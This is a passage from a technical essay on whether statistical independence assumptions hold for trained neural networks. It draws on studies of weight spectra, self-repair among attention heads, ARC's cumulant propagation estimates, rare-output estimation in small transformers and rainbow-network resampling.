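*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that two matrices are proportional in each layer of a trained network. The first is WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and it measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in its input. The second measures how strongly the network's final output responds to each of those directions, averaged over the training data. If the two matrices are proportional, each layer's weights reflect what all the later layers do with its output.

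Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, and consistently higher than the correlation between the trained and initial versions of WᵀW. They also used the rule to find out what a network had learned. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with about 91% accuracy. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced its accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.2 points. Lipstick and the appearance of the eyes are correlated in the photographs, and training had built that correlation into the weights.

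Tansley and colleagues later proved an exact version of the rule for linear networks with balanced layers, with a power that depends on depth. For two layers, WᵀW equals the square root of the other matrix. The two-weight network fits this, since its output has a squared slope of 4 and w₁² is about 2. The rule describes many trained networks well, but they also found nonlinear networks for which no power works. One of them adds ReLU(x₁) to ReLU(x₂). Its two hidden units have no input in common, so WᵀW shows no link between x₁ and x₂, but the output responds to both inputs whenever both are positive.

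### The weights of language models

Studies of language models usually compare the singular values of a trained weight matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values for a large random matrix, with sharp upper and lower limits. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) made this comparison for BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama in *Small Singular Values Matter*. The query matrices had clear outliers, while the attention-output matrices, which write an attention layer's results back into the network, stayed close to random.

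They then checked whether the outliers were related to the data by measuring how much each channel of a matrix overlapped with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In one BERT matrix, the outliers had overlaps above 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance in a space of that size. Pythia showed no such overlap at initialization, but after 1,000 updates the strongest channels of every type of matrix in the block they tracked had started to align with the data. The attention-output matrix later lost most of this overlap, so structure can also fade during training.

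More training usually takes the weights further from random. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text. After 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the singular values of the attention heads had developed a long tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they also had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the random-matrix law nor the standard theory of long tails describes. The same complexity appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.

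Singular values also do not capture everything that training changes. When Borodin and colleagues trained a model further on a specialised subject such as mathematics, its singular values hardly changed, and putting the old values back into the new weights did not affect its performance. The further training had worked by rotating the channels' directions, which singular values do not measure. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives evidence that these directions often correspond to features, the properties of the input that a network represents.

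In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) deleted the outliers and the bulk from the attention matrices to test what each contributes. The table gives accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks).

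| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, intact | 81% | 63% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B without outliers | 26% | 27% | 51% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, intact | 76% | 46% | 79% |
| LLaMA-2-7B without an equal number of bulk values | 71% | 33% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Their definition of an outlier is loose and covers more than a third of the singular values in a typical query matrix, so the result for Mistral mainly shows that the larger singular values matter, which is not surprising. Deleting bulk values is more informative. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting about a fifth of the singular values, all from the bulk, in the value matrices, which determine what information a head passes on, cut the MMLU score from 66% to 25%. Weights that look random by this measure can therefore still hold what the model has learned.

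Training can make the rest of a network depend closely on weights that are random. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier while keeping its first two layers fixed at their random initial values. It reached 46% accuracy on ten classes, against 53.5% when they trained every layer. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The fully trained network still had 50% accuracy, but the accuracy of the one with fixed layers fell to chance. Its later layers had come to rely on the exact random values in the first two. No test of the first two layers alone could have found this dependence, because training had not changed them.

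The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has run into the same difficulty. Its method for random networks tracks the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of each layer, and drops the rest as too small to matter. ARC does not expect the method to work for a network with a random first layer and a trained second layer, because the second layer's weights can make the dropped statistics the largest ones.

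### Very wide networks that barely change

Under some conditions, each weight stays close to its random initial value throughout training, which researchers call lazy training. It occurs when the network's output is scaled so that small, coordinated weight changes are enough to fit the data. In a very wide network, each change can be small because so many units contribute to the output.

For a given input, suppose the output is

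(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N)/√N,

where each output weight aᵢ is 1 or −1 and the unit values hᵢ start out random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms mostly cancel, and the output is typically around 1 or −1. Now suppose that training shifts each hᵢ by aᵢ/√N. Each shift adds 1/N to the output, so all N of them together add exactly 1.

With N = 10,000, each unit has moved by only 1% of its typical size. The correlation between aᵢ and hᵢ is now about 0.01, no larger than the chance variation expected in a sample of 10,000 pairs, so a statistical test could hardly distinguish the trained units from random ones. But an estimate that treats aᵢ and hᵢ as independent misses the entire effect of training on this input, because it gives an average output of 0 when the actual average is now 1.

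In a very wide network, independence is therefore a good assumption for questions about a few units at a time, such as how often two are active together. The assumption is still not safe for the output, because training has coordinated the small changes in order to move the output.

Lazy training also tends to produce worse networks. An image classifier that Staats and colleagues trained this way reached 44% accuracy, compared with 53% for the same network with ordinary training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a network with a fixed first layer fitted its training photographs as well as a fully trained one but made more errors on new photographs. The language models in the previous examples are clearly not in the lazy regime, because their spectra differ too much from those of random matrices. Developers could keep a network closer to random, but it would probably perform worse.

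### Components that compensate for one another

Whole components also depend on one another. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 Small fills in a missing name in a sentence. When they disabled the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads partly took over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to two later heads that normally lower the scores of words the model is about to copy. These two heads lower the name's score less when the disabled heads are no longer raising it.

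McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions. When they disabled one attention layer, a layer shortly after it contributed more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that encourages backups by switching off parts of a network at random, so dropout does not explain the effect. The other attention layers hardly responded in the examples they examined, and the researchers describe a model's layers as loosely coupled overall.

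Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to ordinary text and single attention heads in several model families. They measured how much a head directly added to the score of the correct next word, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Without compensation, the score should fall by the amount the head had added, but for many heads in later layers it fell by less. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose.

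Possibly 30% of the compensation occurs because a transformer, before producing its final scores, divides the combined output of its components by a number proportional to that output's size. Removing a head usually makes the output smaller, which reduces the divisor and so increases every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a formula for this effect. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The other contributions rise by about 0.3, so the score falls by only about 0.2. This would happen to some extent in a random network too, but Rushing and Nanda suggest that the effect is stronger in trained networks because their components' outputs tend to point the same way.

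When components compensate for one another, estimates that treat their effects as separate become unreliable. Suppose head A contributes 0.5 to a score, and head B contributes 0.3 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.2, and removing B alone doesn't change it. Adding the two effects predicts a drop of 0.2 when both are removed, but the actual drop is 0.5. Someone who tests components one at a time could conclude that neither matters much.

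Some results that look like evidence of independence are ambiguous in the same way. Borodin and colleagues found that undoing the further training of any single head changed performance on the new subject by less than two percentage points on average, and that they could undo up to 60% of the heads' changes without a significant loss. The heads may depend little on one another, or the remaining ones may be making up for those that were reset.

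### How much of the third premise holds

Training creates correlations between a network's layers whatever the details of the experiment, because each layer's update is calculated using the weights of other layers. Reused values also create correlations inside hash functions, as the impossible trails in SKINNY and KNOT showed. Gradient descent strengthens whichever connections reduce the loss, so the correlations it creates tend to affect the outputs being trained, whereas nothing in a hash function favours correlations that affect a particular output.

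The other half of the premise, that nothing makes relevant correlations unlikely, is too strong. Width keeps most individual correlations small, a large part of the initial randomness usually remains, and disabling one attention layer often has little effect on most of the others. These limits on dependence may be enough for questions about a few units or about behaviour that training did not target. But they are by-products that nobody maintains. When Keccak's designers learned of a new attack, they added rounds. A developer who finds that a network's layers have become aligned has no similar reason to separate them, because the alignment may be part of what makes the network work.

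Networks have one advantage over hash functions, which is that gradient descent builds their correlations step by step and developers can record every step. ARC hopes to run a second algorithm alongside training that uses these steps to build an explanation of the network's structure, in roughly the time that training takes. If that worked, the estimator could handle any number of correlations created by training, because it would receive a list of the important ones. So far ARC has reported only partial progress, on two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer.

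## How well independence-based estimates work on random and trained networks

The fourth premise is that the correlations training creates affect the quantities researchers want to estimate. Researchers can test this by comparing estimates with measurements, using a random network as a natural baseline. If an independence assumption already fails on a random network, training can't be the only cause of the failure.

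### Random weights do not make a random function

The weights of a random network are independent, but the function it computes need not look random. For a random function with yes-or-no answers, flipping one input bit changes the answer half the time, which is the avalanche effect that hash designers aim for. Changing the answer takes two flips on average, each of a new bit.

Wide random networks are much less sensitive to flipped bits than hash functions are. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied ReLU networks that sort n-bit strings into two classes. Flipping one bit typically changes the network's output by at most about 2/√n of its usual size. If successive changes are independent, they add up like a random walk, and the total change becomes as large as the output itself only after about n/4 flips. In simulations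 with two hidden layers, changing the class took about n/3 random flips. That is about 330 flips for a 1,000-bit string, compared with about two for a one-bit hash. Their formula also implies that a single flip changes the class of a 1,000-bit string at most about 2% of the time.

Choosing carefully which bits to flip changes a random network's answer in fewer flips, but it still takes more than for a random function. The nearest string with a different answer is about √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away on average, or about five for 1,000 bits, compared with one for a random function. De Palma and colleagues found that this distance grew with n in the same way in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

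The last step of the 63% estimate for SHA-256 assumed that the digests of different inputs are independent. This assumption doesn't hold for the outputs of a ReLU network, even before training.

Other activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their sums, can give a different result. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study how strongly a unit's values on two fixed inputs correlate when the weights are random. In a very wide network, the correlation at one layer determines the correlation at the next. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 rises to about 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and continues towards 1.

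This happens because ReLU never returns a negative number, so its average output is positive for every input. That shared average makes even unrelated inputs look alike. Two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, one layer later. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output makes its average zero for Gaussian inputs, and a starting correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs of very wide, deep networks approach independence exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has this zero average. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, but the average is not zero for plain ReLU or for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use.

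Even a network with a suitable activation function falls well short of a hash function. The analysis leaves out effects that shrink only as 1/n, where n is the network's width, so making the outputs exponentially close to independent may require an exponentially wide network. Random circuits built from simple reversible operations on bits achieve that closeness at much more practical sizes.

### Carrying statistics through the layers

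ARC instead estimates the average output of one particular network, with its weights fixed, over random inputs. This estimate depends on how the units inside the network vary together, much as the first step of the SHA-256 estimate depended on the bits inside the program. It does not depend on whether similar inputs get similar outputs.

ARC's method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It calculates statistics for one layer from those of the layer before. The version that tracks means and covariances, called covariance propagation, works like this:

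1. Start with the statistics of the inputs. ARC draws each input independently from a bell curve, so every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. Apply the weights. If the incoming values have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, their weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each weighted sum as Gaussian, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU. A sum with mean 0 and variance 1 turns into an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.
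4. For each pair of different units, multiply the covariance by the probability that the first sum is positive and by the probability that the second is. If both probabilities are 1/2, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.025.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, then apply the last weights and return the mean of the output.

Step 4 is an approximation. If the two sums are Gaussian with variance 1, the exact covariance in the example is 0.0258. The approximation omits terms that contain higher powers of the original covariance. These terms are tiny when that covariance is small, as it usually is between two units in a wide random network.

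The general method tracks cumulants up to order K and uses the independence default for higher orders. With K = 1, it treats different units as uncorrelated. With K = 2, it tracks every pair but assumes that three units have no connection beyond their pairwise ones. It would therefore miss the three-way link between two coin tosses X and Y and the bit X ⊕ Y, which K = 3 would include.

Higher orders quickly require much more memory and computation. In a layer of 256 units, a full table of covariances has 65,536 entries, a table for triples has about 17 million, and one for groups of four has about 4.3 billion. ARC found a compressed form for orders 3 and above that reduces the computation by a factor of roughly n.

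### Results on wide random networks

For a random network of fixed depth, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* shows that the estimate's mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width and K is the order of the estimate. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared error at order 1 and cuts it to a sixteenth at order 4. If the target accuracy is high enough, the compressed version of the method needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling, up to a constant factor. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. Tests with GELU and tanh gave similar results.

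To check the estimates, ARC measured each network's true average output with about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the compressed versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. They did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers once K reached 4.

Depth increases the error because each layer's approximations feed into the next. ARC conjectures that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and its measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error at order 4 by 16, while the sampling error would stay the same. Narrow networks also cause problems, and tracking more statistics can even make the estimate worse. The comparisons with sampling count arithmetic operations, but ARC's method often does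 worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The advantage is larger for rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU in a network with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. An order-3 estimate takes as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling that many times does worse than guessing zero. ARC's estimates had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and they beat every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

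These results are good evidence that independence assumptions can work inside a neural network, even for events too rare to sample. But these networks are favourable cases, because they are wide and shallow, their inputs follow a known distribution, and their weights really are independent.

### A unit is not independent of itself

Even on these networks, the method works only if we treat repeated units correctly. Step 4 applies to pairs of different units. Using it to calculate a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, would give 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34. The terms step 4 leaves out are negligible when the covariance is 0.1 but large when it is 1.

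This variance is 27% too low, and widening the network does not reduce the error. The estimated variance of a unit's sum in the next layer adds up many such variances, and since they are all too low, the errors cannot cancel. If that sum has mean 0, its estimated standard deviation is about 14% too low, and so is the unit's estimated mean after ReLU.

To correct this mistake, ARC's full algorithm handles repeated units separately and, when K is odd, also tracks one extra number, such as the total variance at order 1. When ARC tested a version without these two corrections, the squared error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

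The independence-based estimate failed similarly on the three-input circuit because its two AND gates shared an input. ARC's mistake was easy to repair once the researchers had worked out how the error should depend on width. But it shows that assuming independence by default can fail badly on a random network if an analyst doesn't check which quantities appear twice.

Reusing weights makes this problem harder. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step. The Alignment Research Center expects estimation to be much harder for random recurrent networks than for ordinary layered ones, because shared weights make interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance. Even an untrained network can therefore have correlations that make an estimator fail.

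### Why ARC expects the method to fail after training

Cumulant propagation drops most higher-order statistics, but training can make some of them much more important, as Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. Suppose training produces three units that behave like the coin tosses X and Y and the bit X ⊕ Y. A unit in the next layer that responds only when all three are 1 will never respond, but an estimator that uses only the means and covariances would predict that it responds one time in eight. Such a combination is very unlikely to arise by chance in a wide random network, but gradient descent can produce one if doing so lowers the loss.

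The estimator could track more combinations, but a layer of 1,000 units has about 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. ARC suspects the estimator will need advice about which to track.

For two-layer networks with a trained second layer, ARC's researchers approximate the output before the final activation function with a polynomial in the inputs, instead of tracking the statistics of the hidden units. The polynomial's coefficients determine the mean, the variance and all higher cumulants, but each is an infinite sum.

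If the hidden layer is wide enough, the estimator can receive the coefficients as advice, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. Computing the sums is an unsolved problem unless the hidden layer is enormously larger than the input, in which case brute force works. When ARC described this work in 2025, it had not yet tested the approach in practice.

ARC has also used its estimates to train a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16. Each network had four hidden layers. At each step, the algorithm estimated how much their outputs differed on average and changed the student's weights to reduce the estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step.

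The researchers suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the student moved away from its random initial weights. That is plausible, but both networks are also much narrower than those on which the method beats sampling. The method performs poorly on narrow random networks too, so the experiment is only weak evidence that training caused the problem.

### Small networks trained on simple tasks

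*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reports that Fischer and colleagues used covariance propagation in 2022 to train classifiers for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They gave the estimator separate input statistics for each class, so it did not have to model the pixels of a 1 and an 8 with the same Gaussian distribution. Training can succeed even if the estimates only indicate which changes to the weights would help, so its success tells us little about how accurate the estimates would be on a classifier trained in the usual way.

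Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, compared this kind of training with standard methods on small recurrent networks with 24 to 90 weights. The task was to identify the position of the second-largest number in a list of four to eight.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise accuracy directly. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes whether the network gets a particular example right, so the gradient is zero. Developers usually minimise a loss called cross-entropy instead, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct answer. But an estimate of the accuracy over all possible inputs changes smoothly with the weights.

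Wu's estimator divides the inputs into cases according to which ReLUs return zero. Within each case, the whole network is linear. The largest network in the study applies ReLU 48 times, so there could be up to 2⁴⁸ cases. At each step, the estimator keeps the 10,000 cases with the highest estimated probabilities, treats the inputs in each one as Gaussian, and updates the cases' probabilities using a form of covariance propagation.

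For each of 16 network sizes, Wu trained five networks with cross-entropy, kept the most accurate, and trained it further with each of several objectives. Wu then measured the resulting networks' accuracy by sampling. Training on the estimate often produced a more accurate network than training on cross-entropy, but some other objectives based on sampling did better still.

This is encouraging, although the estimator relies on independence much less than the basic method does. It follows the network's structure case by case and approximates only within each case. Those approximations can still be poor. For example, Wu notes that covariance propagation always gives a positive probability, even to contradictory conditions, and that the result depends on the order in which the conditions are applied.

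The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes how hard it is to estimate the accuracy of similar networks after ordinary training. The table covers three recurrent networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much more efficient than sampling |
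| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

The smallest network's error can be calculated almost exactly. This network takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It effectively compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on the inputs. In the regions that cause errors, these two coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal, which happens for about 1/(2π × 2,048) of inputs, or one in 13,000. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

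In the network with 432 weights, the researchers found that one of the 16 hidden units approximately stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest, and that others store the maximum excluding a different number. But they explained only five units this way, and their approximations were less accurate for more complicated units. The Alignment Research Center says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

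An estimate made without information about the network's structure would treat the network's choice as independent of which of the ten positions is correct, and so predict an accuracy of 10%. The actual accuracy is 95.3%. A few hundred test runs would expose the error, but correcting the estimate from the weights alone is difficult. The network's size cannot be the main obstacle, because it has fewer weights than a single layer in most of the other networks in this section.

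### Rare outputs of small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the most direct test of an independence assumption on trained language models. The test used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on ordinary text and code. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as English words, Spanish words and hexadecimal characters. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest probability of coming next.

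They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times per input source. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

One of the methods splits the list of numbers (512 in these models) that a transformer's final layer produces just before the model chooses a token. One part measures how far the list points in a single direction that favours the target token, and the other contains everything else. The researchers chose the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, then assumed that they are fully independent.

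If that assumption holds, any first part could occur with any second part, so the 65,536 runs provide 65,536² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. The method counts how many of these would produce the target token. This can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. For example, if both parts contribute equally to an event with a probability of one in 100 million, about 10,000 runs could be enough to detect it.

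Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over all eight sources.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
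| Bell curve fitted to the token's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Two parts treated as independent | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Targeted sampling, choosing each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Targeted sampling, choosing tokens jointly | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The independence assumption beat plain sampling on all three models, but its advantage shrank with depth. It reduced the loss by 32% for the one-layer model and by only 18% for the four-layer model. The reduction also varied widely between sources. For the four-layer model, the loss fell from 2.70 to 1.57 on English words but only from 2.48 to 2.43 on hexadecimal characters. All of these scores make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens.

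Wu and Hilton also tried the method with many more runs. Its estimates improved at first but then levelled off, and remained worse than those of targeted sampling. More runs would have fixed the problem if the two parts had only contributed unequally to the event, so Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was at fault. The two parts were uncorrelated by construction but still dependent in ways that affected the probability of a rare token. This is the clearest evidence so far for the fourth premise.

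Targeted sampling, or importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then gives each success less weight to correct for having chosen favourable inputs. One version chooses each input token independently. If the model responds to combinations of tokens, this independence assumption is false and the search will be less efficient because it misses many of the relevant inputs. The weighting still keeps the estimate correct on average.

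Its loss still rose from 1.37 for the one-layer model to 1.92 for the four-layer model, while the version that chooses tokens jointly did about equally well on all three models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are more likely to have complex behaviours that depend on interactions between tokens.

Targeted sampling works only if it finds some inputs that produce the rare output, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen digest, but treating the digest as random immediately gives a good estimate of its probability. An independence assumption is therefore most useful where a trained network resembles a hash function.

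*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies probabilities without assuming independence. It divides a rare event into levels and estimates the chance of reaching each one given that the model has reached the one before. An event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine levels, each with a conditional probability of one in ten. The product of these nine probabilities is exact even if the levels are dependent, because each probability is conditional on reaching the previous levels. Like targeted sampling, though, this method has to find inputs that get close to the rare event.

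Wu and Hilton's experiment covers only one kind of question. They drew each input token independently, although tokens in ordinary text depend on one another. They also looked at a single output token, while the failures that worry alignment researchers would probably involve a long series of outputs or actions. We can't infer from their results how well the same assumption would estimate something more common, such as the model's average score for a token.

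They also don't show how much of the error comes from training, because Wu and Hilton tested only trained transformers. Two parts of an untrained transformer's final layer could also be uncorrelated but dependent. Running the same method on the same model before training and at several points during it would show how much of the error was there from the start and how much training added. ARC's wide networks would be even better for this test. On those with four hidden layers, ARC's method is 10 to 100 times more efficient than sampling before training, so researchers could train such a network and record when that advantage disappears.

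## Independence once known structure is taken into account

An analyst can take into account whatever structure people or algorithms have found in a trained network and treat only the rest as random. This is the main reply to the argument that networks are the more fragile case, because that argument assumes the analyst treats the whole network as random.

Number theorists already work this way. In 2012, Terence Tao described two versions of the presumption of independence. The basic version, the independence default, treats events as independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. The advanced version applies when there is such a reason but nobody suspects any further correlation. It treats the events as conditionally independent, meaning independent once we know what causes the correlation. The corrections to the twin prime estimate use the advanced version.

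Divisibility gives a simpler example. A quarter of all whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so the default estimate of the share divisible by both is 1/24. The true share is 1/12, because these are the multiples of 12. The default estimate is too low because both conditions require an even number. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4, a third by 6, and a sixth by both, so the two conditions are independent there. Since half of all numbers are even, the corrected estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

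Tao has also described how mathematicians divide an object such as the set of primes into a structured part and a random part. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests doing the same with the weights of partly trained networks. The structured part would be whatever training selected to lower the loss, and the estimator would treat the rest as random. The paper leaves the details to future work.

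### Two units that share a feature

Suppose that 10% of a network's inputs contain some feature, such as a wheel in a photograph. Two units each fire on 80% of the inputs with the feature and 5% of those without it. Apart from the feature, they respond to separate and independent parts of the input. Each unit then fires on

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%

of inputs, and the default predicts that both fire on 0.125², or about 1.6%. Treating the units as independent only within each case gives

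0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 6.6%.

This is exact because nothing else connects the two units. The default estimate was too low by a factor of about four. In general, if the feature has probability q and raises the two units' firing probabilities by a and b, the default omits their covariance, q(1 − q)ab, which is about 5% here.

A single fact about the network can correct many estimates. If ten units share the feature in the same way, the default estimate is that all ten fire together on about one input in a billion. The conditional estimate is about 1.1% of inputs, roughly 11 million times higher. Conditioning on the feature accounts for the correlations in all 45 pairs of units and in every larger group.

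Conditioning can also create dependence, so the analyst has to choose carefully what to condition on. Two coin tosses X and Y are independent, but once we know X ⊕ Y, either toss determines the other. Later units in a network combine the outputs of earlier ones, so conditioning on a later unit can make two independent earlier units dependent.

Conditioning on the whole input makes the units trivially independent, because each unit then has a fixed value, but averaging over inputs this way requires running the network on all of them. Conditioning is therefore useful only if a manageable description covers the structure that matters and the remainder behaves as though it were random.

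### Replacing trained weights with random ones

The best direct test of this idea so far is to replace a trained network's weights with new ones drawn at random, using only a statistical description of the trained network. Guth, Ménard and colleagues call the resulting networks rainbow networks in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023).

Drawing each layer separately would not be enough, because later layers come to depend on the exact weights of earlier ones, as Staats and colleagues found. Replacing the first layer with a new draw would make the existing later layers useless. The rainbow model handles this by using a property of wide layers.

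Suppose that the weights w of each unit in a layer are an independent draw from one distribution. For two inputs x and x′, multiply each unit's two outputs and average the products over the layer. In a wide layer, the average is close to

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

where σ is the activation function. Another wide layer with different weights from the same distribution gives almost the same averages. These averages determine the lengths of the layer's output lists and the angles between them, so the two layers' outputs form nearly the same arrangement of points, up to a rotation or reflection. If the next layer's weights rotate to match, the whole network computes nearly the same function.

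In the network with two weights, a rotation can only keep or flip a sign. The weights w₁ and w₂ always end with the same sign, so the product of their averages is 2, the correct value, when that sign is known, and 0 when it isn't.

The rainbow model assumes that later layers depend on earlier ones only through this kind of rotation, and that the units in a layer are independent once we know the earlier layers' weights. The version that Guth and colleagues tested also assumes that the weights are Gaussian. Each layer then needs only a covariance matrix C, which describes how much its weights vary in each direction. The resampling works as follows:

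1. Train a network and estimate C for each layer.
2. Draw new weights for the first layer, using that layer's C.
3. Run the training images through the new layer and the original one, and find the rotation A that best matches their outputs.
4. Draw the next layer's weights with covariance AᵀCA, and continue in the same way through the remaining layers.

The table shows the results for a network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

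| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original trained network | 92% |
| Resampled weights, with the original final classifier rotated to fit | 85% |
| Resampled weights, with a retrained final classifier | 89% |
| Most comparable methods without learned features | Under 83% |
| A stronger method without learned features | 90% |

Resampling kept most of the accuracy but nearly doubled the error rate, from 8% to 15%, so using a resampled network to predict the original's accuracy would give an estimate seven percentage points too low. The retained accuracy is also less impressive because a method that learns no features (last row) can do about as well as the resampled networks.

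These were the widest networks in the experiment, and the match was worse for narrower ones. They were also scattering networks, whose filters for detecting edges and textures are fixed in advance, so training only learns how to combine their outputs. Guth and colleagues say the Gaussian model depends critically on these fixed filters, because no single Gaussian distribution could produce the varied filters that ordinary image networks learn. The model was also inadequate for ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, at the widths people use in practice. Individual units in networks trained on ImageNet sometimes specialise in recognisable things, and covariances cannot describe this specialisation.

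Even on CIFAR-10, the trained weights were statistically distinguishable from Gaussian ones, but accounting for the covariances removed most of the visible structure. In the sixth layer, the share of eigenvalues outside the range expected of a random matrix fell from more than 25% to 8%.

The same experiments give a reason why the model works as well as it does. Training mainly stretched the weights along certain directions, and the units barely moved relative to one another. The weights at time t were roughly

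W(t) ≈ W(0) C(t)^½,

where W(0) contains the initial random numbers. Removing the effect of C from the trained weights therefore nearly recovers those numbers. This is close to the division that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes for, with a structured part that training adds and a random part that was there from the start.

The weights of large language models don't seem to divide so neatly into learned structure and randomness, because Dewage and colleagues found that the random-looking part can hold what a model has learned. Guth and colleagues also cite a theoretical result suggesting that the units in a layer stop being independent if training continues indefinitely, because together they fit the target more accurately than independent draws could.

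Later work builds the idea into training. *HalfNet* (Alpaydın, 2026) gives each unit fixed random numbers. It then trains a few scaling factors and a matrix, shared by the whole layer, that turns these numbers into weights. On handwritten digits, a network with 64 hidden units reached 95.3% accuracy with a shared matrix of rank 16, compared with 97.1% when training adjusted every weight. On CIFAR-10, the method matched ordinary training with about an eighth of the parameters when applied only to the large, fully connected layer. Accuracy fell when it was also applied to the layer of image filters.

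HalfNet is weaker evidence than the rainbow experiment that the rest of a network is random, because training adjusts the shared matrix with the random numbers already in place. The matrix may therefore suit those particular numbers. Drawing new numbers after training would test this, but Alpaydın's experiments keep the original ones.

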